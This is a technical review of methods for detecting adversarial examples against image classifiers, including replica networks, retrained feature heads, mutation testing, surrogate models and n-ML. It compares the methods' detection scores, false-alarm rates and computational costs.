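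The false-positive rates were very low because Sivamani and colleagues trained the detectors on adversarial images from the same attack that they used in the test.

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*, also train on adversarial examples. They join the activations of all the target's fully connected layers into one list and train a six-layer "alarm" network to classify such lists as benign or adversarial. They apply the method to images, film reviews and speech recordings. They recommend a separate alarm network for each attack method, but expect their approach to work against unknown attacks too, because they found that it generalised between different sets of adversarial examples.

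Zheng and Hong reproduce results in which an older detector of this kind scored 98% on the iterative attack used in its training but 49% on DeepFool, which is no better than guessing. I-defender and NIC, like the replicas, avoid depending on a particular attack by training only on legitimate data.

### Retrained features without a replica

U-CAN, a more recent method from *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), produces clusters like those of the latent defender while leaving the target in place. It freezes the target and attaches a small head to each of several layers. Each head reduces its layer's activations to a shorter list, averages over positions in the image and normalises the result to length 1. During training, the head learns a centre for each class and pulls legitimate images towards the centre of their class.

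The training loss, ArcFace, makes this harder by adding a margin to the angle between an image and its own centre. Suppose the margin is 20 degrees, and an image lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 50 degrees from the nearest wrong one. The loss treats the image as if it were 60 degrees from its own centre, so training keeps pulling it closer to that centre.

U-CAN passes the retrained features to an existing detector, so Mizrahi and colleagues could compare them with the original features on the same targets and attacks. The detectors included deep neural rejection (DNR), which uses support vector machines at several layers, and deep k-nearest neighbours (DkNN), which looks up the most similar legitimate examples. With the retrained features, the average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, rose from 78.3% to 90.1% for DNR and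 from 82.1% to 87.3% for DkNN.

The results vary widely around these averages. On vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, DNR's F1 score rose from 66–69% with the original features to 93–99% with the new ones. A detector that flags everything scores about 67% if half the inputs are adversarial. But on a ResNet-50 that classified six ImageNet categories, DNR already scored about 99% with the original features, and the heads reduced this to 91–97%. Across all 54 combinations of data set, target and attack setting, the new features improved DNR in 35 and DkNN in 45. Retraining the features often helps a lot, but a defender should first check whether the original ones already work.

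The scores are also optimistic, because Mizrahi and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each combination of target and attack, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do. An existing detector that reconstructs the image with a separate network averaged 88.9% in the same tests, so a detector can score well without reading the hidden layers.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, read the original's layers without rearranging them into clusters. They hypothesize that an attack's disturbance grows sharply at a few points in the network rather than evenly. To test this, they compared images with altered versions in 12 combinations of data set and model. The disturbance from 87.5% of attacks grew, somewhere in the network, beyond the limit set by harmless changes such as cropping or random noise, compared with 3.6% for the harmless changes themselves.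 On average, the largest single jump accounted for 70% of an attack's total amplification.

In use, the detector has no clean version of the image to compare with. Instead, small networks trained on legitimate data try to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last hidden layer. An attack that disturbs one layer in an unusual way should make that layer hard to reconstruct. The resulting score, called Recovery Testing, is:

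RT = (log n − H) · log(average error)

Here n is the number of reconstructed layers and H is the entropy of the errors after softmax. H equals log n if all layers have the same error and falls towards zero if one layer's error is much larger than the others. With three layers, errors of 3, 3 and 3 give a score of 0. Errors of 1, 1 and 7 have the same average but give a score of about 1.17, because most of the error is in one layer.

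Recovery Testing (RT) cannot check the output layer, because there is no later layer to reconstruct it from. Yun and colleagues therefore add Logit-layer Testing (LT) to check that layer. The defender learns up to six image transformations that disturb the hidden layers of legitimate images but leave the predicted class almost unchanged. At run time, the target also processes the transformed images, and LT rises if the output changes a lot compared with the hidden layers. To get the combined score, RLT, the defender converts RT and LT to positions on a normal distribution of legitimate scores, then squares and adds them. For example, positions 1.5 and 2 standard deviations above the average give 6.25.

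| Data set and attack | RT | LT | RLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign method | 0.9993 | 0.9750 | 0.9985 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 0.9999 | 0.9960 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.8538 | 0.9747 | 0.9595 |
| ImageNet, fast gradient sign method | 0.9431 | 0.9618 | 0.9760 |
| ImageNet, projected gradient descent | 0.9999 | 0.9789 | 0.9999 |
| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner | 0.9218 | 0.9406 | 0.9119 |

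The table gives AUC scores. AutoAttack combines several attack methods, and Square Attack searches for a successful change without using gradients. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack on ImageNet, the combined score did worse than either of its parts. Squaring may be one reason, because it makes a legitimate image with an unusually low score look as suspicious as one with an unusually high score.

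These ImageNet results are higher than the 0.820 to 0.908 that one replica achieved on ten categories, although the target was a newer network and the attack settings were different. The method also needs no class labels, which retraining a replica requires. But for the CIFAR-10 target, it adds more parameters than a full copy would, 1.49 times as many as the target itself has. U-CAN's heads make up about 1% to 25% of all parameters, depending on the target.

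Yun and colleagues also set the threshold on legitimate images not used to train the detector. With 5,000 such images and a desired false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is the 4,751st-lowest score. On another 5,000 images, the actual rate was 5.6%, compared with 6.9% for a single San Diego replica at the same setting. A replica could use the same procedure, so this doesn't count for or against copying.

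### When a full replica is still justified

If the defender can read the target's layers, the best place to start is with those layers, adding small heads if the original features separate attacks poorly. A full replica is then justified only if it beats the heads on the same target at the same false-positive rate. It might do so if the target's early layers discard details that would reveal an attack. The U-CAN experiments did not include a full replica, so they don't show how often one would beat the heads, but they do show that much of the benefit of retraining is available without one.

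If the target runs on a sealed chip, the defender needs a copy but does not have to retrain all of it. The same is true if the copy's only purpose is to run the detector on separate hardware. An exact copy with heads attached would provide both the target's true activations and the better-separated clusters, while retraining the whole copy would lose the true activations.

Fully retrained replicas are most useful when a defence needs several detectors with different weaknesses. Heads on one frozen network all depend on the same activations, so an attacker who can make those activations look normal for the wrong class gives every head misleading input. Replicas retrained in different ways do not share this weakness, because each computes its own activations from the image.

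## Detecting attacks by disagreement between models

Sixteen replicas retrained in the same way on the same images might all miss the same attacks, so the San Diego group trains each new replica on images that the previous one handles badly. Other researchers have tried randomly altered copies, simpler models, and networks trained to make different mistakes.

### Training a chain of replicas

The chain starts with one latent defender, which learns from ordinary images. Rouhani and colleagues take the part of its loss that measures the distance from an image's activations to the centre of the correct class, and calculate how that distance changes with each pixel. They add this gradient to the image and train the next defender on the result:

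x′ = clip(x + ∂‖Cʸ − f(x)‖²/∂x)

Here f(x) is the first defender's normalised activations, Cʸ is the centre of the correct class, and the clip operation keeps every pixel within the permitted range. For example, two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.95 and gradients 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.7 and 1, because the clip operation reduces 1.05 to the maximum of 1.

In the first defender, the altered image lies farther from the centre of its true class than the original did. The next defender learns to place the altered image near that class's centre. Rouhani and colleagues repeat this step for each further defender. They call the defenders *negatively correlated*, meaning that each should place well the images that the previous one places badly. An attacker who follows one defender's gradient then moves the image in a direction that the next defender's training has already covered. The researchers expect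 an attacker to need a larger change to the image to fool all the defenders at once.

This is close to adversarial training, although the alterations do not come from a known attack and need not change the target's label. Only the first defender learns from legitimate images alone.

The published formula has no step size, so the size of each alteration depends on how steeply the squared distance changes. If an image's activations coincide with the centre, that gradient is zero and the image stays the same. Retraining pulls most images close to their centres, so unless the group's software rescales the gradient, many of the images passed down the chain may hardly change. In that case, the replicas would be more alike than the term "negatively correlated" suggests.

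### Combining the alarms

Each defender gives a verdict dₙ, which is 1 if it flags the input and 0 if it does not. Rouhani and colleagues combine the verdicts with a formula called *noisy-OR*:

probability of attack = 1 − (1 − P₁)^d₁ × (1 − P₂)^d₂ × … × (1 − P_N)^d_N

The weight Pₙ is the probability that an input is adversarial if defender n flags it. The system raises an alarm when the combined probability is at least 0.5. Suppose three defenders have weights of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. The first can trigger an alarm alone, but the other two can do so only if both flag the input, which gives a combined probability of 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58.

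To estimate the weights, the group takes some of the training images, makes adversarial versions with several attack methods and counts how many of each kind a defender flags:

Pₙ = flagged adversarial images / all flagged images

A defender that flags 900 of 1,000 adversarial images and 50 of 1,000 legitimate ones gets a weight of 900/950, or about 0.95. Calculating the weights therefore requires examples of attacks, even though the replicas are not trained on them.

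With equal numbers of adversarial and legitimate images, any defender that does better than guessing gets a weight above 0.5. A single flag then always raises an alarm, so noisy-OR gives the same decisions as a plain "or". Defenders that do not flag an image have exponents of zero in the formula, so if one defender flags an image and 15 do not, the 15 leave the result unchanged.

The weights depend heavily on the share of adversarial images in the set used to estimate them. If only one image in 10,000 were adversarial, the same defender would get a weight of about 0.002. Even if 16 such defenders all flagged an input, the combined probability would be about 3%, so the system would never raise an alarm. Rouhani and colleagues do not report the share they used, but the false-alarm rates on MNIST rise with every added replica, as they would if one flag were usually enough to raise an alarm.

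### False alarms on MNIST

The table gives the false-positive rates that Rouhani and colleagues measured at two settings of the security parameter. It also gives the rates that would result if every replica had the same false-positive rate as the first and raised false alarms independently. With 16 replicas at 6.9% each, for example, the combined rate would be 1 − 0.931¹⁶, or about 68%.

| Replicas | 1% setting, measured | 1% setting, if independent | 5% setting, measured | 5% setting, if independent |
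|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 5.7% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 11.1% | 16.2% | 24.9% |
| 8 | 7.8% | 21.0% | 21.9% | 43.6% |
| 16 | 8.4% | 37.6% | 27.6% | 68.1% |

The measured rates are much lower, so the replicas must often flag the same legitimate digits. At the 5% setting, 16 replicas produce as many false alarms as four or five independent ones would, and at the 1% setting, as many as three would. This overlap helps the user by reducing false alarms. But it also means that the replicas' errors are positively correlated, at least on legitimate digits, since negatively correlated alarms would overlap less than independent ones and push the rate above 68%. The errors are probably correlated because some digits are oddly drawn and look unusual to any detector.

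Whether rejecting 27.6% of legitimate inputs is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial and the system catches every attack, it also rejects about 2,760 legitimate inputs for each attack. At the 1% setting, the figure is about 840 with 16 replicas and about 290 with one, and at any of these rates a person who had to review every alarm would soon stop taking them seriously.

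Adding replicas can improve the detector. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Rouhani and colleagues report an AUC of 0.76 with one replica and 0.96 with eight. AUC accounts for false alarms, so a stricter threshold alone would not explain the improvement. The attacker in this test did not know about the replicas. On MNIST, the group found that extra replicas also stopped more attacks by an attacker who knew about them.

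### Why duplicates catch faults but not attacks

Engineers have long used exact copies to detect hardware faults. A fault, such as a flipped bit in memory, usually affects only one copy, so the outputs differ if the fault changes the answer. But an adversarial image produces the same wrong label in both copies, so comparing their outputs does not detect the attack.

*On the Modular Redundancy of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) applies this method, called dual modular redundancy, to neural networks. Two copies run side by side, and a comparator reports an error when they disagree. To save power and chip area, the group also tries duplicating only the most vulnerable neurons, such as those with large weights, because a network tolerates many faults in the others. They then fine-tune the partly duplicated network so that faults in the remaining neurons affect the two outputs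 differently. In preliminary tests, the system missed almost no faults even without full duplication. But each test flipped a single random bit in a random parameter, which is much milder than a deliberate attack. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that an attack that chooses its bits carefully cut the accuracy of an 18-layer image classifier from 68.9% to 0.1% with 13 flips.

DeepDyve replaces the second copy with a much smaller *checker* network, which learns to imitate the large network's outputs. If the two labels match, the system accepts the answer. If they differ, the large network processes the input again and the system accepts its second answer, whether or not it matches the checker's. This assumes that a temporary fault will not recur in the next run.

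The checker makes mistakes of its own, and each one can trigger an unnecessary second run. The extra computation is therefore roughly the checker's relative size plus the share of inputs on which the networks disagree. Li and colleagues give an example with a large network that is almost always right:

| Checker's size relative to the large network | Checker's accuracy | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
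| 1% | 80% | about 21% |
| 5% | 92% | about 13% |
| 10% | 94% | about 16% |

The smallest checker requires the most computation overall here because it disagrees with the main model so often. The designer can reduce disagreements by merging classes that the checker confuses, such as cats and dogs, but the checker then misses faults that make the main model mistake one for the other. The designer can also give more weight to dangerous errors, such as reading a stop sign as a yield sign. In tests on four image collections, DeepDyve removed up to 90% of the risk from faults while adding about 10% more computation.

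The second run would not help against an adversarial image. Even if the checker resisted the attack and disagreed, the large network would repeat its wrong label and DeepDyve would accept it. A defender could instead treat disagreement that remains after the second run as an alarm, but then every mistake by the checker would raise a false alarm. With the 92% checker, the defender would reject about 8% of legitimate inputs.

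### Randomly altered copies

A defender can also make copies of a network disagree by altering them slightly. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) create hundreds of these altered copies, or *mutants*, without retraining. Their most successful method picks neurons at random and multiplies their weights by −1. At the settings in the table below, this affects about 12 of the 236 neurons in the MNIST network and 40 of the 7,914 in the CIFAR-10 network. They discard any mutant whose accuracy falls below 90% of the original's.

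For each input, the detector calculates the label change rate, the share of mutants that label the input differently from the original network. The table shows the average rates over 500 mutants.

| Images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, correctly classified | 3.9% | 5.1% |
| Legitimate, misclassified | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 54.5% | 27.9% |
| Jacobian saliency map attack | 59.1% | 47.8% |
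| Carlini and Wagner | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| DeepFool | 50.3% | 47.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the images lie to the boundary between two classes. An attack that makes the smallest possible change leaves the image just across that boundary, so a slight shift of the boundary puts the image back in its original class. If so, the method may have a weakness, because an attacker who pushed the image further into the wrong class should get fewer label changes.

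To save time, the detector tries one mutant after another and stops once it has enough evidence. It caught 96.4% of adversarial images on MNIST after an average of 74 mutants and 90.6% on CIFAR-10 after 86. Legitimate images can take longer. With the published MNIST settings, 15 label changes in a row trigger an alarm, but the detector needs about 320 mutants to accept a digit whose label never changes.

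The detector also rejected 10.3% of correctly classified images on MNIST and 26% on CIFAR-10. Swapping neurons within a layer, a gentler mutation that keeps the copies closer to the original model, reduced the false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 to 15.4% but also lowered the detection rate to 56.6%.

Randomly damaged copies of a network detect attacks surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, mutants with inverted neurons reached an AUC of 0.896 against the fast gradient sign method, 0.973 against the saliency map attack, 0.974 against DeepFool and 0.926 against Carlini and Wagner. Each score is within 0.02 of that of the San Diego group's 16 trained replicas. The targets and attack settings differed, and there were far more mutants than replicas, but these figures give little reason to think that careful retraining is necessary to detect standard attacks on small photographs.

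*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) detects attacks on models that describe pictures in words. It feeds the model's description to an image generator and compares the generated picture with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a dog as a bus, the generator draws a bus and the pictures do not match. The comparison uses image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. Before each use, the defender selects encoders at random and adds a little random noise to their weights. The mismatch reveals the attack, while the noise is meant to stop an attacker from preparing an image for one fixed set of encoders.

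In tests with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, MirrorCheck's random version classified about 62% to 99% of images correctly, depending on the model, the attack and the settings. Fares and colleagues conclude that moderate noise works best, but their results don't consistently show this. In one test with ten encoders, the largest noise gave the highest accuracy, 99.2% compared with 97.5% for the smallest.

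They also tried having five models describe the same picture and raising an alarm if the descriptions differed greatly. This scored only 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing. One likely reason is that a picture can be described correctly in many ways. If one model writes "a man on a horse" and another "a rider crossing a field", both may be right, so the detector has to distinguish different wording from different content. A classifier with ten fixed labels avoids this problem.

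### Second opinions from other kinds of model

A defender can also use a different type of model instead of an altered copy. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023) train simple models, called *surrogates*, to predict the target's answers. They include decision trees, logistic regression, support vector machines and a method that looks up the nearest known examples. A small change designed to fool a deep network may affect these models differently.

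The detector can compare the target and a surrogate in three ways:

- *Prediction deviation* flags an input if the two labels differ. It has no threshold, so its false-positive rate depends entirely on how well the surrogate imitates the target.
- *Distance deviation* adds up the differences between the probabilities that the two models assign to each class. If the target gives (0.9, 0.1) and the surrogate (0.2, 0.8), the distance is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The possible range is 0 to 2, and the user sets the limit.
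- *Confidence drop* flags an input if the surrogate gives its own preferred label too low a probability, even if both models choose the same label.

Feldsar and colleagues set the thresholds to give 5% false positives on the training data and combined the results of several surrogates by vote. With a support vector machine, most distances were close to 0 for unaltered images and close to 2 for adversarial ones on all three data sets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures).

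They report results comparable to those of four established detectors across 23 attack settings. Some of these attacks are easy to see because they change pixel values by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose which surrogates to combine by testing them on adversarial images, so the final detector depends on examples of attacks.

Independence was harder to achieve on CIFAR-10. Surrogates that worked from the raw photographs, or from a summary of their edges, were too inaccurate to use, so Feldsar and colleagues gave them the target's activations from just before its last layer. These surrogates disagree with the target much less on legitimate photographs but, like heads on a frozen network, they no longer process the photograph independently.

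*Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2018) uses a second neural network called a *triplet network*. This network trains on three images at a time, two of the same class and one of another, and learns to place the matching pair closer together. It classifies a new image by measuring its similarity to 50 random training examples from each class and converting the average similarities into probabilities.

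The detector compares the probabilities that the two networks give to the target's chosen label and flags the image if they differ by at least 0.4. For example, if the target gives "three" a probability of 0.95 and the triplet network gives it 0.30, the difference is 0.65 and the detector flags the image. If the triplet network gave it 0.70, the difference would be 0.25 and the image would pass.

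On unaltered images, the triplet network agreed with the target, a small network called LeNet, 90% of the time. A detector that required identical labels would reject one legitimate image in ten. The 0.4 threshold changes this figure, because a disagreement between two uncertain networks may fall below it.

### Training networks to make different mistakes

Adam and colleagues also tested why some attacks transfer from one network to another. Suppose an attacker makes a small change to an image by following the gradient g₁ of one network. The effect on another network with gradient g₂ is approximately

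ε g₁ · g₂ = ε ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ cos θ

where ε sets the size of the change and θ is the angle between the gradients. An exact copy has the same gradient, so cos θ is 1 and the attack transfers fully. If the gradients are at right angles, as (3, 4) and (4, −3) are, the product is zero and the attack has almost no effect on the second network. The approximation holds only for small changes, since gradients vary from place to place.

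To check this, Adam and colleagues made versions of LeNet with noise-removing networks at different points and attacked the version with them at all three points. A variant whose gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with that of the attacked version misclassified 95.9% of the Carlini and Wagner images, while a variant with a similarity of 0.19 misclassified 0.2%. They then trained eight pairs of networks to have parallel gradients and eight pairs to have gradients at right angles. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the right-angle pairs.

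These experiments suggest that a defender can train for disagreement directly, as the San Diego group tries to do with its chain. But about one attack in six transferred even when the gradients were at right angles, and an attacker who has both networks can look for a direction that affects both.

Giving networks different architectures may not stop attacks from transferring between them. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2019), in *n-ML*, made adversarial CIFAR-10 images with one group of networks and tried them on others of different depth or width. The other networks gave the wrong label that the attacker had chosen in 98.6% of cases. The rate was 43.1% on MNIST and 20.2% on a set of traffic signs. The attacks used several techniques to improve transfer, so simpler attacks may transfer less often. The San Diego group reports low transfer for its replicas, but the CIFAR-10 result makes it doubtful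 that this would hold against an attacker who tried to make attacks transfer.

n-ML trains each network to give adversarial images a different wrong label. Before training, the defender draws a random rule that maps every class to another class. With three classes, one network might use cat → dog, dog → ship and ship → cat, and another cat → ship, dog → cat and ship → dog. If an attacker alters a picture to make ordinary networks answer "cat", one of these networks should answer "dog" and the other "ship". Both still learn to label unaltered pictures correctly. The system accepts a label if enough networks agree on it and rejects the input otherwise.

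On CIFAR-10, the specially trained networks gave the attacker's chosen label in fewer than 0.01% of cases. Their average accuracy on unaltered images was 92.9%, compared with 95.2% for ordinary networks. When Sharif and colleagues required all five networks in a group to agree, the system correctly classified 84.8% of legitimate images. If the networks had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been about 69% (0.929⁵). It was higher because the networks often made mistakes on the same images, as the replicas did on MNIST, so the system rejected fewer legitimate inputs.

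Requiring fewer votes gives a better balance. A group of nine networks kept 94.5% accuracy on legitimate images, and no attack succeeded against it when the attacker was unaware of the defence. The test used only 512 images, so it could easily have missed a success rate of a few tenths of a per cent. The attacks were also generated by projected gradient descent, the same method that produced the training examples. NIC, the layer-checking detector, had caught over 90% of attacks in its developers' own CIFAR-10 experiments, but it did so badly in this test that its results fall outside the published graph.

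n-ML differs from a replica in that it does not protect an existing network. The vote of the group replaces the target's answer. It also needs a reasonable number of classes. A malware scanner that chooses between "safe" and "harmful" has only one rule available, which swaps the two, so all its networks would make the same mistake.

### How different the second model can be

Two classifiers with different accuracies must disagree on some legitimate inputs. If the target is right on 99% of them and the second model on 92%, their labels differ on between 7% and 9%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, flagging every disagreement raises about 700 false alarms per attack even at the 7% rate.

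A more accurate second model does not solve the problem by itself. Two models that are each right 95% of the time can disagree on 0% to 10% of legitimate inputs. To disagree rarely, they must make mostly the same mistakes. Models that make the same mistakes on ordinary images may well do so on adversarial ones, as exact copies always do.

n-ML partly escapes this trade-off because its networks share many ordinary mistakes but respond differently to adversarial images. They can do so because their training includes adversarial images and specifies the wrong answers. The defender therefore has to know roughly what attacks will look like, which is the dependence that the San Diego group wanted to avoid. Its chain needs less knowledge of this kind, since the alterations come from the replicas' own gradients, but the MNIST results do not show how much the replicas differ on attacks aimed at the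 target.

A disagreement on a legitimate input can be useful, because if the target has made an ordinary mistake, the alarm prevents a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues count naturally misclassified images as adversarial, and their mutants changed the labels of these images about a third of the time, compared with 4% to 5% for correctly classified ones. A count of false alarms should therefore separate the correct answers that a detector blocks from the mistakes it prevents.

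The acceptable false-alarm rate also depends on what happens after an alarm. Sharif and colleagues suggest that a phone could ask its owner for another photograph, or that a guard could check a visitor whom a face-recognition system has rejected. If false alarms on two photographs are independent, a rate of 27.6% per photograph means about 7.6% of legitimate users would fail twice. The real figure would probably be higher, because a face or room that looks unusual in one photograph is likely to look unusual in the next.

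## What a replica costs in computation and exposure

Each replica is about as large as the target network, so checking an input with one replica roughly doubles the computation, and using 16 replicas multiplies it by about 17. The MNIST network in *DeepFense* has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. One pass through it takes about 2.3 million multiplications, so labelling a digit and checking it with 16 replicas takes about 39 million. The device also has to store 7.3 million weights instead of 430,000.

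### Doing less work per replica

The detector never uses the replica's own label, so a replica can stop at the layer it monitors. In its main experiments, the San Diego group monitored the second-to-last layer, where stopping early saves very little. In the MNIST network, it avoids 5,000 of the 2.3 million multiplications. A replica that monitored the first convolutional layer could skip 87% of the work, but the group did not test whether such an early layer reveals attacks equally well.

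Sharing layers could save more. If the defender keeps the copy's first layers fixed during retraining, their activations match the target's, so the device needs to compute them only once. The two convolutional layers account for 82% of the multiplications in the MNIST network. Sharing them would let the target and 16 replicas run with 3.8 times the multiplications of the target alone, instead of 17 times. Memory use would hardly fall, because each replica would still have its own fully connected layers, which contain 94% of the weights. The replicas would also be less independent, much like separate heads on one frozen network. These savings are calculated rather than measured, because Rouhani and colleagues retrain the whole copy.

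They do compress the monitored activations, using principal component analysis. This method finds the directions in which data vary most and describes each item only by its position along them. Rouhani and colleagues keep enough directions to preserve more than 99% of the variation, which reduces the 500 activations of the monitored MNIST layer to ten numbers. The conversion is a matrix multiplication,

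T = XW

where X is the list of activations and each column of W is one of the directions kept. The replica can do this in one additional layer. With 500 activations and ten directions, that layer needs 5,000 multiplications, exactly as many as the replica saves by leaving out its last layer.

Compression therefore doesn't reduce the computation in the pass through the network, but it gives the device less to store and compare. This matters most at early layers. The first convolutional layer of the MNIST network produces 11,520 activations, and a detector there would otherwise need a centre of that length for each of the ten digits. Compression may also hide some attacks, because it discards the directions in which legitimate data hardly vary, where even a small displacement is suspicious. Rouhani and colleagues do not compare detection with and without compression.

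The input defender has a cost of its own. To rebuild a patch, it finds the dictionary entry that matches best, adjusts the proportions of the entries chosen so far, and repeats the search on whatever remains. The time this takes is proportional to

n(kl + k²)

where n is the number of pixels in the patch, l the number of dictionary entries and k the number of entries used. With 7 × 7 patches, 225 entries and an assumed k of 5, each patch takes 56,350 operations. Sixteen patches cover an MNIST digit, so the check takes about 900,000 operations, or 40% of a pass through the network.

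### Running the replicas side by side

Once trained, the replicas do not depend on one another's results, so they can all run at the same time. With enough hardware, the user waits only for the slowest one. The total computation stays the same, however, and so does most of the energy it uses.

Rouhani and colleagues ran their replicas on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire after manufacture. The scarce resources on these chips are fast memory and DSP units, the small circuits that multiply and add. The group's software chooses the number of defenders and how many processing units each one gets, subject to time and memory limits and to

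defenders × processing units per defender × DSP units per processing unit ≤ DSP units available

Suppose a chip has 800 DSP units and each processing unit uses ten. Ten defenders fit on the chip if each gets eight processing units. Giving each defender 16 makes it faster but leaves room for only five. The software can also run defenders one after another on the same circuits if the user can accept the delay.

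On SVHN, the larger of the group's two FPGAs ran eight defenders at 1,400 images a second. An embedded ARM processor could run only one at that speed, which reduced the AUC from 0.96 to 0.76. At that rate, the FPGA has 0.7 milliseconds for each image, so it must do about 400 multiplications per clock cycle to complete eight passes through the SVHN network. The comparison is with a small processor, so it doesn't show how many defenders a graphics chip could have run.

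The group compared the energy efficiency of FPGAs and graphics chips, using one latent defender and one input defender. The table shows how many times more images per second per watt the FPGAs processed than two of Nvidia's small Jetson boards.

| FPGA | Jetson TK1, processor only | Jetson TX2, processor only | Jetson TK1 with graphics chip | Jetson TX2 with graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zynq | 38 | 6.2 | 9 | 2.74 |
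| UltraScale | 193 | 31.7 | 45.7 | 41.5 |

The last figure may be a misprint for 14.5, because the UltraScale is 15 times as efficient as the Zynq in the last column but only about five times as efficient in the other three. Either way, the advantage is much smaller when the cheaper FPGA is compared with the newer graphics chip.

### A comparison by a rival team

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) compares replicas with its own detector, which reads the target's layers. For each input, the detector picks the neurons that contributed most to the answer. If a score of 10 is the sum of contributions of 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the detector must account for 80% of it, it picks the first two neurons. It then does the same for each of those neurons, layer by layer, back to the input, which gives a path through the network. A legitimate picture labelled "cat" should follow much the same path as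 the cats in the training data, and a learned classifier checks whether it does.

To compare Ptolemy with DeepFense, Gan and colleagues wrote their own version of DeepFense with 1, 8 and 16 replicas and simulated both on the same chip design. The target was a ResNet-18 classifying CIFAR-10 images. Ptolemy's least accurate variant, FwAb, picks out strongly activated neurons while the next layer is running. Its AUC was on average 0.11 higher than DeepFense's with 16 replicas, and it added 89% less time and 59% less energy than DeepFense did with one replica.

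Both halves of this result need caution. Gan and colleagues call their reimplementation "best-effort", and they had an interest in the outcome. Their accuracy figures also conflict with the San Diego group's. In the 2018 article, the 16 replicas' AUCs on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.935 across five attacks, so even a perfect detector could lead by only 0.065. Gan and colleagues say they took DeepFense's accuracy from its own papers and also ran additional experiments, but a lead of 0.11 requires lower scores than those. Against the Carlini and Wagner attack alone, they report 0.96 for Ptolemy and 0.93 for DeepFense, a lead of only 0.03, and the DeepFense figure agrees with the 2018 article.

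The timing is odd too. Gan and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 with FwAb takes about 2.1 times as long as the network alone, so the detector adds the time of 1.1 passes. If that is 89% less than a replica adds, one replica adds the time of about ten passes, although it should need only one. Gan and colleagues do not explain the figure. Their version may have included the input defender, whose repeated searches are poorly suited to such a chip.

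Ptolemy's speed also depends on special hardware. On a chip with 5.2% more circuitry, FwAb added only 2.1% to AlexNet's running time and 16% to its energy use. In ordinary software, the basic version of the method made AlexNet 15.4 times slower and ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, 50.7 times slower. Without the special chip, running several replicas might therefore take less computation than reading the target this way.

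Other detectors that read the target's activations need no special chip. In *New Adversarial Image Detection Based on Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues feed activations from several layers of the target into a network with about 2 million parameters, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Their detector checks an image in less than 4.6 milliseconds on a Tesla K80, an old graphics card.

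### When the target changes

If a company retrains its traffic-sign classifier on new photographs, the replicas' weights still derive from the old version. The replicas may keep working for a while, because the detector needs only a label from the new classifier. But the detector may reject signs that only the new classifier has learned to recognise, and it has no cluster for a new class. Rouhani and colleagues did not test outdated replicas, so it is unclear how quickly the replicas deteriorate.

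Rebuilding the replicas takes time because the defender has to retrain them in a chain, one after another, then refit the distributions and reset the thresholds. Updating the weights for combining the alarms also requires new adversarial images.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) transfers a detector to a new network instead of starting again. The detector converts the activations from each of four stages of the target into a list of 128 numbers. It measures how similar the four lists are, mixes information between similar ones, and calculates the probability of an attack. Unlike a replica, it trains on adversarial images as well as legitimate ones.

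When a new network replaces the old one, Vashagh and Razavi-Far keep the part of the detector that compares the lists. They retrain only the small layers that produce the lists, and add a correction:

corrected list = v_new + 0.1 · tanh(R(v_new, v_old))

Here v_new and v_old are the lists of numbers that the new and old networks produce for the same image, and R is a small network that learns the correction. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so no number in the list can change by more than 0.1.

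The table shows average AUCs for three changes of network: from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, which is from a different family. The attacks targeted both the classifier and the detector.

| Images | Old detector, unchanged | New detector from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.336 | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| STL-10 | 0.400 | 0.803 | 0.776 |
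| SVHN | 0.161 | 0.819 | 0.938 |
| All three | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.877 |

Without adaptation, the old detector does worse than guessing because it rates legitimate images as more suspicious than adversarial ones. GraphRectify does better than a new detector overall, but not on STL-10, a photograph collection with fewer labelled images. It also does worse when the defender has only 1% of the training data for the new network, with an average AUC of 0.764 compared with 0.789 for the new detector. With 5% or more of the data, GraphRectify does better on average.

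The comparison may favour GraphRectify somewhat. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the new detectors trained for five rounds of at most 2,560 images each, while the part that GraphRectify reuses had already trained for ten such rounds on the old network. But on SVHN the new detectors trained for 30 rounds, and GraphRectify's lead was largest there, so short training can't explain the whole lead.

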